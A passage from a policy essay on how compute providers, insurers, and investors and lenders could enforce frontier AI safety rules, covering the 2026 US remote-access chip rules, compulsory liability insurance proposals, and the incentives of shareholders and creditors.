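The threshold is a rough measure even of size. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that their total compute use may be two to four times what the final run requires. A customer might therefore exceed the threshold without having trained any single model that does. A customer might also stay below it by dividing a project among several providers, as money launderers split their deposits. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell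 each other.

### Shenzhen University's rented chips

In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases. One showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, bought through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. The account gave the university access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not export to China without a licence.

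Amazon said it complied with American law, and it probably did, because the law did not treat renting out a chip in another country as exporting it. Amazon therefore had no duty to find out who was using the account. The case still shows how a provider can miss a user the government would want it to notice. Amazon's direct customer was the intermediary, and the evidence about the university was in Chinese procurement records, where journalists found it, rather than in Amazon's data centre.

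Egan and Heim's proposal would have required providers to investigate anyone renting capacity through an intermediary, but only above the threshold. Even at a low price of $2 per chip-hour, with every chip running at full speed, $28,000 would buy about 5 × 10²² operations, or one four-hundredth of the amount used to train GPT-4. A scheme aimed at frontier models would be right to ignore a purchase that small. But such purchases would matter if hundreds of intermediaries were making them for the same laboratory, and a provider that checked only the name on each account would not notice the connection.

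### The law in late 2026

The American government first tried to make compute providers check their foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed that providers verify these customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025. The identity checks also rested on an order from his first term, but the proposal was still a draft when Lu wrote.

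Attention then moved to Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that BIS had issued several opinions since 2009 treating cloud services as outside its powers. It cites reports that China could rent computing power equal to 670,000 H100s, enough to increase the country's supply for advanced AI by about 60 percent in 2026. The US government had little information of its own. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that an American agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips overseas in August.

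The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly. A companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Senate text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS warns that a company could therefore avoid it by training a model on the same chips through a managed platform. The House text is broad enough that it might also let BIS restrict access to AI models.

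A less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). That might help a provider that already wants to report a customer, but it gives providers that would rather not know about misuse no reason to look for it.

BIS has since acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, controls remote access by requiring licences for the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. An overseas data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies after receiving the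 chips. Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS threatens to restrict future chip supplies to any that continue without one. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, in one data centre or a linked group. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, that many would take about two years to do the computation used to train GPT-4. The rule is therefore much stricter than Egan and Heim's proposal for the companies it covers. It also limits capacity at any one time, which a data centre operator knows before signing a contract, whereas the total number of operations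 becomes clear only as the customer uses the machines.

The rule appears to leave out data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. Another difficulty is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. To catch it, the data centre would have to distinguish training from recommendation work, which is much less reliable than counting chips.

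The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but it places the resulting duties on the model's developer, not on the company that rented out the machines. A separate EU directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and the EU collects data on the energy use of large data centres. These duties overlap with the first two roles that Heim and colleagues describe, but don't require a provider to investigate or refuse a customer.

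American law has also focused on who is using the chips. Under the November rule, a provider does not have to ask whether an American frontier developer has followed its own safety framework.

### The cost of losing a very large customer

On the willingness test, checking large customers costs a compute provider little, because there are few of them and the provider already has much of the information, but refusing one could be extremely expensive.

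Some providers depend heavily on a single AI developer. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in unfulfilled commercial contracts, and it disclosed that about 45 percent of this came from OpenAI. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion in November 2025, and press reports put one contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion. CoreWeave told investors that Microsoft had supplied 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. These sums are revenue, not profit, and the contracts run for years. But a provider that has borrowed money to build data centres for one customer would have trouble paying its lenders if it turned that customer away. Some providers also own shares in the developers they serve.

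Suppose a provider that ignores a violation has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and that being caught would cost it $5 billion in penalties and lost reputation. Ignoring the violation therefore has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the provider would do better to drop a customer that brings in $50 million of profit but keep one that brings in $3 billion. Under a law with these penalties, providers would be most likely to refuse small customers and least likely to refuse the few companies able to train the most dangerous models.

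Long contracts also bind the customer, so a provider is less likely to lose business by enforcing rules in milder ways. A developer committed to years of payments is unlikely to leave because its provider asks for proof of ownership or files a report. The government could therefore more readily expect providers to keep honest records and file honest reports than to cut off a major customer on their own initiative. It would be safer for an official to order the disconnection, so that the provider only had to comply.

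The November rule threatens data centres with a heavier penalty than a fine, because nobody may sell new chips to one that is caught. If a data centre could lose $50 billion in future business this way, a 20 percent chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of $10 billion, enough to make it refuse even the $3 billion customer. The threat is believable against a medium-sized operator in Malaysia, but much less so against Microsoft or Amazon, because a large part of the economy depends on them.

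### Where else a developer could go

A provider's refusal may only delay a developer that can turn to another provider. Anthropic, for example, has worked with both Amazon and Google, and other large developers also use several providers. The law would therefore have to place the same duty on all providers. Heim and colleagues also want providers to report in the same format, so that officials could notice a developer spreading one project across several clouds.

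Foreign providers are harder to cover. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big training run, and that American companies owned most of them. They feared that strict rules in the United States alone would drive customers to foreign providers over time. The November rule reduces that risk because foreign data centre operators also want American-designed chips. The chokepoint is then the supply of chips, and cloud companies enforce the rule because they need more of them.

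That leverage will weaken if Chinese chips improve or if American ones reach China illegally. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports an estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China and use overseas data centres to run the finished models. If so, rules for cloud providers will affect how widely those laboratories can offer their models more than whether they can build them.

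Developers that own their data centres don't need a provider. Google rents computing power to others and trains its own models on the same kind of infrastructure, while Meta builds mainly for itself. Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim would consider making such companies keep the same records, though they think this would probably need new legal authority. These records might be useful, but the company would still be policing itself unless the government inspected it or hired an auditor.

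### Clear limits and vague suspicions

A compute provider is much better suited to limiting who may use computing power, and how much, than to judging whether a model is dangerous. It can check a company's name against a list, as an airline clerk checks a face against a passport, and add up the chip-hours the company uses. It has no comparable way to assess a model's safety, and its staff have no particular expertise in this.

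The 2024 proposal mixed the two. It would have required reports on large models with "capabilities that could be used to aid or automate" malicious cyber activity, and its examples included tricking people into revealing information and generating misinformation. Almost any good language model could help with these. Lu points out that the draft did not explain how to determine a model's capabilities, although it left the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce. A provider facing a large fine for not reporting would have been wise to report every large training run by a foreign customer. Officials would have learned only that the runs were large, and they could have learned that by setting a simple threshold, without requiring anyone to guess a model's capabilities.

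Defensive reporting would do less damage here than in banking, because even a very cautious provider has few customers large enough to report. Needless refusals are a bigger danger. Egan and Heim's possible signs of high risk include a director or senior manager affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, and large data transfers to such a country. Many legitimate start-ups would show such signs. A provider that feared losing its chip supply might turn them away without investigating, as banks do when they close charities' accounts.

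The first weeks of the November rule offer only a hint of this. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the same research firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled, and says banks have put related loans on hold. Much of this may be business that BIS wanted to stop. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which would cause delays even if every data centre judged its customers perfectly.

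Providers could still help enforce safety rules if somebody else judged whether developers complied. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained any required approval. The provider would only have to check that the document was genuine. Requiring an auditor's certificate in the same way would give the certificate more force, since a developer without one could not rent the computers. But it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to the developer.

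### The constitutional objection

Lu argues that some forms of monitoring would violate the US Constitution. If the government made a provider search a customer's data, the provider might count as the government's agent. The search would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The big providers promise customers privacy and sell encryption that even their own staff cannot undo. A customer that had encrypted its files would have a strong claim that it expected them to stay private.

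Lu also raises the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts have often treated computer code as expression, so an order to write a decryption tool could amount to compelled speech. Lu has similar doubts about making a provider say whether it thinks a customer's model is dangerous. But Lu thinks the government can probably require providers to report objective facts, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Customers already share that information with the provider, which collects it for its own business reasons.

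Supporters of the four roles mostly accept that boundary. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to use billing information, and Heim and colleagues say that the affected customers would be large companies, not private individuals. They hope that new "confidential computing" tools will eventually let a developer prove a fact about its training run, such as what type of data it used, without revealing anything else. They concede that detailed measurements of chip activity might expose something about a customer's data even if the provider never opens a file.

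The objection is weakest against the November rule, because foreign companies using data centres abroad have little claim to American constitutional protection. It would matter much more if Congress extended monitoring to customers in the United States. Most of the developers that American safety rules would need to cover are based there, and they could afford to take the question to the Supreme Court.

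## Insurers as enforcers

An insurer that covers a reckless developer has to pay the people the developer's model later harms, up to the limit of the policy, while a compute provider that rents chips to the developer owes them nothing. A lax insurer therefore loses money whenever a customer has an accident that the insurer could have prevented, even if nobody ever asks how carefully it checked. A paid auditor loses money for a poor audit only if somebody finds out about it, and in the earlier example the chance of that was 5 percent.

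The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out how dangerous its customer is, but it can still insure a dangerous customer if the premium is high enough.

### What an insurer can do to a customer

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers regulate the people they cover, including research and dealings with public regulators. Five of the seven matter most for enforcement.

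| Tool | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Car insurers often take 20 percent off for a device that helps to recover stolen cars | The insurer must be able to tell careful customers from careless ones |
| Deductible | The customer pays the first part of every loss | Means little to a company that has gone out of business |
| Condition | Cyber insurers require a second proof of identity at login | The customer may comply only on paper |
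| Inspection | Pollution insurers send engineers to look at landfills | The customer may prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions |
| Refusal | The insurer declines to cover a company, or to pay one that lied on its application | Another insurer may accept the company |

An insurer's refusal to cover a company is most powerful when the company can't operate without insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. Officials can misuse this power, as New York's regulator allegedly did against the National Rifle Association.

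### The dispute over moral hazard

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. The difference between the two is the net regulatory effect, and it can be negative.

Suppose an uninsured company has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Once insured, the company takes less care, so the chance rises to 1.5 percent and the expected harm to $15 million. If the insurer then imposes strict conditions that cut the chance to 0.8 percent, the expected harm falls to $8 million, which is $2 million less than with no insurance. If weak conditions cut the chance only to 1.2 percent, the expected harm is $12 million. That is $3 million less than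 without the conditions, but still $2 million more than with no insurance.

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can reduce risk and sometimes regulate better than the government. They summarized the argument in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Insurers also know a lot about which precautions work, often more than the companies they cover.

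Competition should also favor policies with strict conditions. Suppose the conditions in the example cost the company $2 million a year in precautions and the insurer $1 million in inspections. A policy without conditions would have to cost at least $15 million. A policy with them could cost $9 million, so the company would save $4 million even after paying for the precautions. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance for injuries at work. Employers with more claims pay higher premiums, and there is some evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

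Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers' rules usually undo part of the moral hazard that insurance created, as the weak conditions do in the example, and seldom make customers safer than they would have been without insurance. One obstacle is that after an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a cheaper policy.

The two sides can read the same evidence differently because they use different baselines. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. But those drivers were already insured, so the study doesn't show that they drove more safely than they would have without insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance itself makes drivers less careful.

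### Trout's two steps

Trout (2025) cites both studies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and tries to establish when each side is right. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI and would probably gain from the policies he recommends. He finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

If courts and markets worked perfectly, companies would take the right amount of care without insurance, and insurers could not improve on that. Trout sees much room for insurers to improve on the care that frontier AI developers take. The developers are racing for market share. Each pays for its own safety research, but its competitors share the benefits. A serious accident at one would damage the reputation of all. Their founders also tend to be optimists, and the industry has not yet had a disaster that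 would make it more cautious.

Trout thinks insurers have the most to correct where accidents are rare, severe and harmful to outsiders, because the market protects outsiders less than it protects buyers.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. Trout doubts that this applies to the largest AI companies. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves. A judgment of that size would probably have bankrupted several smaller developers, based on the 2025 figures he used.

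This weakens the simplest case for insuring Google. A policy would shift some of Google's potential losses to an insurer without increasing the total money at risk, and that shift by itself makes Google less careful. The case has to rest on the insurer judging rare dangers better than Google does, or being less tempted to ignore them.

Trout's second step is to ask whether insurers would actually use their tools.

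| | Insurers do more to prevent harm when | They do less when |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | They cover a few large companies with good records | They cover many consumers or small firms |
| Risk | One policy could cost them a great deal, and the law is clear about who pays | Harm appears decades later, or criminals keep changing their methods |
| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it jointly | It is a general insurer without relevant experts |
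| Market | One insurer covers most of the industry | Rivals can profit from safety work they did not pay for |

The liability rule matters because a liability insurer pays only what courts make its customers pay. If a good lawyer reduces claims more cheaply than a safer product, the insurer will hire the lawyer. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might even save money by keeping safety practices lax across the industry, because courts often judge negligence by what is normal in the field.

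Research on pollution insurance broadly fits the framework. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful. But Trout relies mainly on economic theory and does not estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

### Fire insurers, car insurers and cyber insurers

People who think insurance can regulate often cite fire insurers. These insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires. Weil points out that the laboratory earned its authority during the decades when it answered to insurers, rather than to the manufacturers who pay it now.

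Two years later, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. State and local governments almost always turn these codes into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers encourage this by grading how strictly each community enforces its code and basing premiums on the grades.

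American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959 and publishes crash-test ratings. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says these efforts contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They may have, but the paper doesn't estimate the insurers' share, and better roads, seat belts and medical care must account for much of the fall. The evidence for the institute's headlight ratings is more direct. Cars with better ratings crash less often at night, though this may be partly because careful drivers choose better cars.

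Weil thinks the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong. Another possible explanation is that carmakers neither choose nor pay the tester, just as the factories in the Gujarat trial neither chose nor paid their auditors. The ratings would be harder to trust if carmakers could take their business to a rival institute.

Cyber insurance, which pays for damage done by hackers, was supposed to have similar benefits, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' efforts did little to reduce their customers' exposure. Insurers began with poor data because the law did not require companies to report most attacks. Hackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware, software that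 locks up a victim's files until somebody pays, and doubled or tripled many premiums.

Insurers mostly assessed a company's defences by sending it a long questionnaire. The answers could show that the company used encryption, but not whether it had set it up properly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often saved nothing on its insurance. In the earlier example, such a company would pay $15 million for its policy with or without the $2 million of precautions, so it would have no reason to take them.

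Insurers had better tests available, but many kept the questionnaires because they feared that upset customers would go to a competitor. Auditors also risk losing clients by being strict. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. Without such records, insurers had no reliable way to learn which safeguards worked.

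Schwarcz and Wolff's verdict may be slightly harsh. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a normal precaution. Trout's later article adds that insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual form. These are improvements, though they came after insurers had been selling cyber insurance for two decades.

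Cyber insurers made money for much of that time. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American insurers paid only 32 cents in claims for every dollar of cyber premiums. An insurer can roughly match its total premiums to its expected claims by charging big companies more than small ones, without giving any company a reason to be safer. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers may even gain from more danger, because the ransoms they pay fund further attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers would deliberately make risks worse.

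### Why fires were easier than hackers

A badly insulated wire behaves the same way from year to year, so a laboratory can test it once and write a standard that lasts. A hacker, however, can read the standard and look for a way around it. Fires and car crashes are also hard to hide, whereas a company can often keep a cyberattack secret. Insurers therefore had decades of visible fires and crashes to learn from, but only scattered, unreliable reports of cyberattacks.

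Fire and car insurers also paid jointly for testing, whereas cyber insurers mostly assessed customers one at a time while competing for their business. Joint funding meant that no single insurer had to risk annoying its own customers, and that rivals who used the results had helped to pay for them.

AI has some features of each. Anyone with access to a model can test it cheaply and repeatedly, whereas nobody can test a nuclear meltdown that way. Crashes by self-driving cars are public and fairly easy to count. But Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have at least as much trouble with chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as they had with hacking. Many failures will stay private, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved. The technology also changes so fast that last year's losses may come from systems nobody uses any more. Trout and the two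 sceptics agree that laws requiring developers to disclose risks and incidents would help.

### The insurance market in 2026

Most business policies now in force don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and businesses generally assume it includes losses caused by AI. Insurers are now trying to exclude those losses. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval gives an insurer the option to exclude AI when it renews a policy, so these figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

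CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in America and says insurers are regulating by withdrawing cover. The first claim seems too strong while most old policies still apply, but the point about withdrawal is a useful warning. By the leverage test, refusing cover improves a customer's conduct only if the customer could get cover by behaving better. A hospital that could get cover by testing its diagnostic software has a reason to test it. But if the insurer excludes all AI regardless of testing, the hospital can only give up the software or use it uninsured.

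The exclusions vary, however. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer expressly covered the threat, expressly excluded it, left it unclear or had no public position. The paper found that insurers were sorting risks by type. Munich Re, for example, focuses on models whose accuracy declines over time, Armilla on false statements by chatbots, and Coalition on faked audio and video.

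The map shows what insurers advertise, which may differ from what they would pay. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they say a stricter test based on contract wording would have found much less cover. They think the hardest new problem is that so many businesses depend on the same few models. An insurer's customers usually have accidents at different times, but one faulty update could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

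Specialist policies are also small, with upper limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An insurer with so little at stake has limited influence over companies of this size.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a plan for insuring AI agents. Its co-authors include Weil and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, as well as one researcher from GovAI, an AI policy institute. The paper argues that policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared infrastructure, including an incident database, common standards and models of large simultaneous losses. Insurers would set prices partly by testing a customer's agents, much as a security firm tests a network by trying to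 break in. They could not wait for claims data to accumulate, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

The plan draws on the lessons of cyber insurance, especially on shared data and direct testing. But it advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so the exclusion protects insurers from a disaster they could not afford. It also means these policies would put little pressure on frontier developers.

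### Weil's compulsory insurance

Weil wants to create that pressure by law, by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would do the job that the FRONTIER Act gives to an IVO, and could hire the same experts or pay an independent firm to evaluate a model. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough capital, but would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil says Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act.

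A policy would last a year and cover the whole developer, so minor updates would not need a new contract. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more where they were uncertain, and a developer could reduce its premium by making its systems easier to examine. Unlike the failed California bill, the plan would not protect developers from lawsuits.

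Protecting companies from lawsuits would defeat the purpose. The Institute for Law & AI says in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable for it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies mostly on disclosure and caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

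Sceptics also doubt that insurers could set a sensible price. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and can set it high when they know little. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers were assuming about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. This turned out to be roughly right, and much closer than a government report's estimate of one in every 20,000 years.

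Trout adds that even crudely priced premiums would help. If premiums rose with the scale of a developer's operations, they would discourage it from expanding too fast, but they would not reward it for being careful. This benefit is much smaller than replacing an expert auditor, and such premiums would resemble a tax, which the government could collect without involving insurers.

Competition for premiums is a more serious problem. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, so it could look for one that asked few questions. Weil answers that a lenient insurer has to pay for its mistakes. That works well for frequent losses but badly for rare ones. Suppose the true chance of a disaster at a developer is 1 percent a year, and an insurer wins its business by assuming half that. The insurer has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. If it covered five such developers,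 the chance would still be about 60 percent. By then the person who set the price may have collected ten years of bonuses and left. Capital rules would make the insurer hold reserves, but the regulator would have to know how risky the developers were to set the amount.

Some losses would be too large for any insurer. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, while all American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. Weil notes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a company facing damages it could never pay has no financial reason to care if the harm gets worse. He concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks, award punitive damages after near misses, and consider making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster at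 any one of them. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, mostly reduce extreme risks too.

A large developer could also satisfy the law by insuring itself. Many big corporations, including Google and Microsoft, own a captive insurer, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive with enough capital could meet Weil's minimum, unless Congress ruled captives out. It would do nothing to check the developer, because the developer would own it. But a developer that insures itself still loses its own money in an accident, so a captive adds little moral hazard.

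### Trout's narrow mandate and the mutual

Trout would forbid captive insurers. His mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer rated highly for financial strength.

The large amount is meant to make inspection worthwhile for the insurer. In the earlier example, strict conditions reduced the chance of an accident by 0.7 percentage points and cost the insurer $1 million in inspections. If the policy paid at most $100 million, the conditions would save the insurer only $700,000 a year in claims, so it would do better not to inspect. If the policy paid up to $1 billion, they would save it $7 million. A broad law that required modest cover from thousands of businesses would therefore lead to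 much less inspection for the money.

Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He expects hardly anyone would sell more than $500 million of it. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

To fill the gap, he wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. The mutual would probably be the only insurer of its kind, so a developer could not leave for a more lenient one. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies create a joint pool, which would probably charge more. The American nuclear industry uses both arrangements. Reactor operators own a mutual,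 and a pool called American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find.

A mutual would do more than Weil's plan to stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer, but the companies under inspection would elect the board that oversees the inspectors. No single developer would control the board, but together they might agree to go easy on a risky practice that all of them found profitable. Developers also compete fiercely, and each would have to let an organisation run by its rivals examine its most valuable secrets. Nuclear operators had less to fear from one another. A strong public regulator also inspected the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of their safety record is due to insurers. Even nuclear operators formed their mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

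## Investors and lenders as enforcers

Shareholders have less reason than insurers to discourage a developer from gambling, because they own part of whatever it wins, while an insurer collects the same premium however well the developer does and can only lose money on the gamble. But investors can have far more leverage than insurers, because developers need huge sums to pay for computing power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds from its initial public offering in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

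### Leverage before and after payment

An investor has the most leverage before it pays. It can, for example, refuse to invest unless the company accepts outside safety audits, or pay in instalments as the company meets agreed targets. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its profit-making arm by the end of the year. OpenAI finished the reorganisation in October. The condition concerned the company's legal form, not safety, but it shows the kind of change an investor can ask for before it pays.

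Anthropic's share sale shows how that leverage disappears. The chipmaker AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Google had offered a further $20 billion, also subject to conditions. At the sale, AMD paid $2.5 billion and Google paid $10 billion, and both sums counted towards what they had promised. Zinner points out that Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that $12.5 billion.

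After paying, an investor has only the rights it bargained for. A board seat gives it information and a vote on who runs the company, but a director must act for the whole company, not for the investor who nominated her. Shareholders without a seat can elect directors and approve mergers, usually at an annual meeting, but they rarely vote on anything as specific as releasing a model. They can also sell their shares. The company loses no money when they do, because another investor buys the shares, but if the sales lower the share price, the next fundraising is harder and employees' stock is worth less.

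Lenders keep more of their leverage, because a borrower has to repay the money and often needs to borrow again. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping net worth above a fixed amount. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand immediate repayment, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation Within Firms* (2026) explains that this right puts lenders in a strong position to influence the company's decisions. A lender can also refuse to renew the loan when it expires, which is a serious threat to a company that can't borrow elsewhere.

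### Who wants the gamble

Suppose a developer's shares are worth $100 billion and it owes a bank $10 billion. Releasing a new model early has a 90 percent chance of adding $20 billion to the value of the shares and a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that makes the shares worthless and does $500 billion of damage to other people.

| | If the release succeeds (90%) | If it fails (10%) | Expected result |
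|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Gain $20bn | Lose $100bn | Gain $8bn |
| Bank, which recovers half the loan | No change | Loses $5bn | Loses $0.5bn |
| Everyone else | No change | Lose $500bn | Lose $50bn |

The shareholders would want the early release. Making the developer liable for the damage would not change their minds, because the accident would already make their shares worthless and they cannot lose more than that. Liability would do more to deter smaller accidents, which the company could survive and pay for.

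The bank would oppose the release, but only to protect its own $0.5 billion. An extra five percentage points of interest would compensate it for the risk, just as a high premium compensates an insurer. One of Anthropic's loan agreements works roughly like this. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year on $10 billion of notes.

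Some lenders watch for illegal conduct even when the law doesn't require them to. Jotwell mentions banks that monitor borrowers for violations that might reduce the value of the collateral, the property a lender can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. For example, a factory that pollutes its own land makes that land less valuable. But a chip is worth the same whether it has run a safe model or a dangerous one, so a bank with a claim on a data centre mainly needs to know that somebody will want to rent it.

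### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

An index fund owns shares in almost every large listed company, so it could lose money on its other holdings when one company does widespread harm. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in 2020 that such investors have a financial reason to make oil companies cut their emissions, even if it lowers those companies' profits. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose model might damage the rest of the economy.

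Suppose a fund manager's clients own 5 percent of the developer in the example and 5 percent of every other listed company. If the other listed companies would suffer $20 billion of the expected $50 billion in harm, the clients would gain $0.4 billion on the developer but lose $1 billion elsewhere, so they would be better off if the developer waited. If those companies would suffer only $5 billion of the harm, the clients would gain $0.15 billion overall and should support the release, although everyone else would still expect to lose $45 billion.

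The fund manager has a much weaker incentive than its clients. If it charges 0.1 percent of assets a year, the clients' $0.6 billion loss in the first case costs it $600,000 in annual fees, which might not pay for one serious campaign. Another legal scholar, Roberto Tallarita, points out that a manager owes a duty to the investors in each of its many funds. A policy that helps its global fund could hurt its technology fund. Broad funds also own chipmakers and cloud companies, whose profits grow when developers expand quickly. Under the theory, diversified shareholders therefore have some reason to prevent a disaster that would hurt the whole stock market, but much less reason to care about harm to people outside the market.

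### What lenders do after a breach

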